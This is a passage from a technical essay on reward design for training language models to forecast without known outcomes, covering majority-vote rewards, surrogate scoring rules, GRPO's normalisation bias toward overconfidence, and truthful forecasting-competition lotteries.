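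Zuo and colleagues explain the success on AIME partly by what they call a "lucky hit". Although only 37 percent of the labels were right at first, 92 percent of the rewards were, because wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly got 0. This figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose three of ten responses give the same wrong number, one is right, and six give different wrong answers. Six of the ten rewards are then correct, but the three responses that get 1 are all wrong and the right one gets 0.

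The method therefore depends on how well the model can already solve the problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer has the majority. Otherwise, training rewards the popular wrong answer, which then gets more votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to break this loop by checking answers with a tool. As *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the label also discards the rest of the vote, so a correct answer that loses the vote gets the same low reward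 whether it appears in 45 percent of the samples or 1 percent.

Like rewards for right answers, rewards for matching the majority push a model towards giving the same answer in every sample, even when the majority is wrong. The vote share is then no longer a usable measure of confidence.

### Correcting for unreliable peers

Other people's reports can replace the outcome without this distortion if the scorer knows how often they are wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, work this out for yes-or-no events. The scorer has a reference answer that may be wrong. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference is "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the truth is "no". For a reported probability r of "yes", write L₁ = (1 − r)² and L₀ = r² for the Brier losses under the two outcomes. The surrogate loss is

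[(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the reference is "yes",

[(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the reference is "no".

If the truth is "yes", the first line applies with probability 1 − e₁ and the second with probability e₁. In the average, the L₀ terms cancel and L₁ has the coefficient [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀), which is 1. The expected loss is therefore L₁, and by the same steps it is L₀ when the truth is "no". These are the ordinary Brier losses, so honest reporting is optimal.

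With e₁ = 0.3 and e₀ = 0.1, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects the reference to be "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. He should report 0.58 under the plain Brier loss against the reference, but 0.8 under the surrogate loss. The correction fails only if e₁ + e₀ = 1, because the reference then carries no information about the truth.

The scorer still needs the two error rates, and Liu and colleagues estimate them from agreement among peers. For each event, the scorer takes three other forecasters and turns each one's stated probability into a random "yes" or "no" with that probability. Across many events, he counts how often one such answer is "yes", how often two both are, and how often all three are. If π is the share of events that happen, these frequencies are

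π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀,

π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²,

π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The three equations in three unknowns have two solutions, because swapping "yes" and "no" gives a second one. If the frequencies are 0.34, 0.202 and 0.1378, either 40 percent of events happen and the peers have the error rates above, or 60 percent happen and the peers are usually wrong. The scorer must therefore know whether more or less than half of the events happen, and the share can't be exactly half.

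The method also assumes that events are independent and similar in advance, and that each forecaster uses the same reporting strategy on all of them. Forecasters' information must also be independent given the truth, so that they have no shared source of error. Under these conditions and with enough events and forecasters, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly whatever strategies the others use, as long as their reports carry some information. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that the method's scores tracked forecasters' true accuracy better than those of existing methods that also work without outcomes.

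Correcting for errors adds noise. The gap between a forecaster's two possible losses grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀), which is 1.7 in the example but 5 if both error rates are 0.4. A scorer who relies on inaccurate peers therefore needs many more events to tell forecasters apart.

Repeated draws from one language model badly violate the independence assumption. In the QNLI test described earlier, the model's two judgments nearly always matched, even when they were wrong. Three such draws would nearly always match too, so the equations would give estimates close to zero for both error rates. Using several models helps only insofar as they make different mistakes.

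### Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares draws with one another even when the outcome is known. Its standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each draw's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *SelectTTRL* (2026), for example, applies this division to majority-vote rewards.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards does little harm when each answer is either right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the chance of a correct answer. Forecasts of uncertain events are different, because the standard deviation of the rewards depends on how the event turns out.

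If an event has a true probability of 0.7, two draws might report 0.69 and 0.71. The higher report's Brier loss is 0.012 lower than the other's if the event happens and 0.028 higher if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.3 × 0.028, the two effects cancel on average and the reports stay near 0.7.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The higher report now gains one unit with probability 0.7 and loses one with probability 0.3, so the net upward push is 0.4. With two draws and a true probability t, the push is 2t − 1 wherever the reports are. Reports therefore rise all the way to 1 if t is above one half and fall to 0 if it is below. At exactly one half there is no push, so nothing brings a wrong report back to 0.5.

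Larger groups have the same problem once their reports cluster. If the reports lie close to r, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true odds with

t/(1 − t) × r/(1 − r).

This holds for every smooth strictly proper loss, because properness fixes the ratio between the loss's slopes under the two outcomes. With t = r = 0.7, training pushes the model's reports towards 0.84, and that target rises as its reports rise.

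*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, by Bereket and Leskovec (2025), showed this in training. Their simulation had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes", and a minimal model that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The reward in both cases was the logarithmic score. They compared GRPO with a version that omits the division, with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other draws, and with PPO, which subtracts a prediction of the reward from a separately trained model.

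| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO ended with a report of 0.99 or 0.01 for every category. Its calibration error is the one expected when answers given with 99 percent confidence are right 75 percent of the time. Accuracy barely differed between the methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

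The gene result somewhat overstates the damage in practice. GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec kept a late checkpoint to see where the model would end up. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward would have stopped sooner. Bereket and Leskovec didn't train with the Brier loss, but their calculations show a similar bias with it.

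In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to events with several outcomes. In a large group, the division trains the model towards probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs. This doesn't always cause overconfidence. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores vary twice as much when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does, the target is about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter than the truth and has a different top answer. When they trained a forecasting agent, the division made its probabilities worse but left the accuracy of its top outcome largely unchanged.

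Subtracting the group's average is harmless only if each draw's reward doesn't depend on the other draws. The fair reward for sampled answers does, because it penalises matching draws. With two draws, a match lowers both rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the penalty completely. Only the reward for being right remains, and the model learns always to give the most likely answer. With four draws, subtracting the average changes the tournament's best distribution of answers from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.475, 0.325, 0.175 and 0.025.

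Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* and test it on survey questions, where the model should give each answer as often as people do. As they had predicted, training a 9-billion-parameter model with two draws per question made it collapse onto the majority answer, which raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their remedy, crediting each draw with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

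### One prize for the best forecast

With two samples, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as Gao and colleagues note. The normalized rewards then depend only on which report did better. Forecasting competitions for people have the same flaw when they give the prize to the best total score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* gives an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize by predicting one event. They believe its probability is 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first has the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so he expects to win with probability 0.2. If he reports 0.95 instead, he wins whenever the event happens, which he expects with probability 0.8. His expected Brier loss rises from 0.160 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on whose score is better. The second forecaster can reason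 the same way and report an even higher probability.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

A contest without randomness cannot make honesty strictly better than every other report. With n yes-or-no events there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and so only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a report could win. A forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so if the other forecasters' reports are fixed, at least two of his must win in exactly the same outcomes. If one of those two is his honest report, he has no reason to prefer it to the other.

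### Event lotteries

The solution in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* is to let scores determine chances of winning. For one event and F forecasters, each forecaster's chance is

1/F + (average Brier loss of the others − own Brier loss)/F.

These chances are never negative and always sum to 1. A forecaster can change only his own loss, so he maximises his chance of winning by minimising his expected loss, which he does by reporting honestly. In the example, the first forecaster's expected chance of winning is 0.505 if he reports 0.8 and 0.494 if he reports 0.95.

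Subtracting the others' losses is essential here. Dividing each forecaster's score, 1 minus his loss, by the total score would also make the chances sum to 1, but it can reward a dishonest report. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.5 and his rival always reports 1. An honest report gives him a 3/7 chance if the event happens and certainty if it doesn't, or 71 percent on average. Reporting 0.8 raises this to 74 percent. The total differs between the two outcomes, so dividing by it distorts the report, just as dividing by the standard deviation does in GRPO.

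Multiplying scores by a factor that depends only on other people's reports can cause the same problem, because those reports are usually related to the outcome. In another example from the paper, an expert competes with three less reliable forecasters, and the factor rises with the reports of two of them. The factor tends to be larger when the event happens, so an expert who believes the probability is 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.84.

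With several events, the simplest lottery averages each forecaster's chances of winning over the events. This lottery is truthful even if the events are related, but no forecaster's chance can exceed 2/F, where F is the number of forecasters. A perfect forecaster among 100 would win at most 2 percent of the time, however many events there were.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1. Honesty is optimal only if each forecaster believes that the outcome of each event, and the others' reports on it, are independent of the outcomes and reports for every other event. Winning one more lottery can change who gets the prize only if the count is close. If an event's outcome were evidence about how close the count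 was, a forecaster should shift their report towards the outcome under which an extra win would be more likely to decide the prize.

If forecasters tie for the most wins, the contest picks one of them uniformly at random. Giving the prize to the tied forecaster with the lowest total Brier loss would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, even though it would look fairer. The organiser must also wait until all reports are in before drawing any winners.

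However, this version favors the better forecaster much less strongly. Suppose every event has a probability of 0.8, and one forecaster honestly reports 0.8 while the other always reports 1. Over 100 independent events, the honest forecaster has the lower total Brier loss more than 99 percent of the time. But he wins each lottery with a probability of only 0.52, so he takes the prize about 66 percent of the time. He would need about 3,400 events to take it 99 percent of the time.

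Picking the best forecaster reliably takes more events when there are more forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) considers F forecasters, one of whom is perfect while the rest are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability 2/F, and each of the others wins with probability just under 1/F, so one of them can easily win more lotteries by chance. When F is large, picking the perfect forecaster reliably takes more than (F/4) log F events, or about 115 for 100 forecasters. The paper therefore relaxes exact truthfulness to reduce the number of events needed.

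For two forecasters and one event, no truthful contest can do better than the lottery under mild conditions, so a truthful contest must give up some accuracy. This isn't necessary when a developer compares finished models that nobody tuned to win the comparison. Because the models' reports are already fixed, the developer can identify the better model from total proper loss, using far fewer cases than the lottery would.
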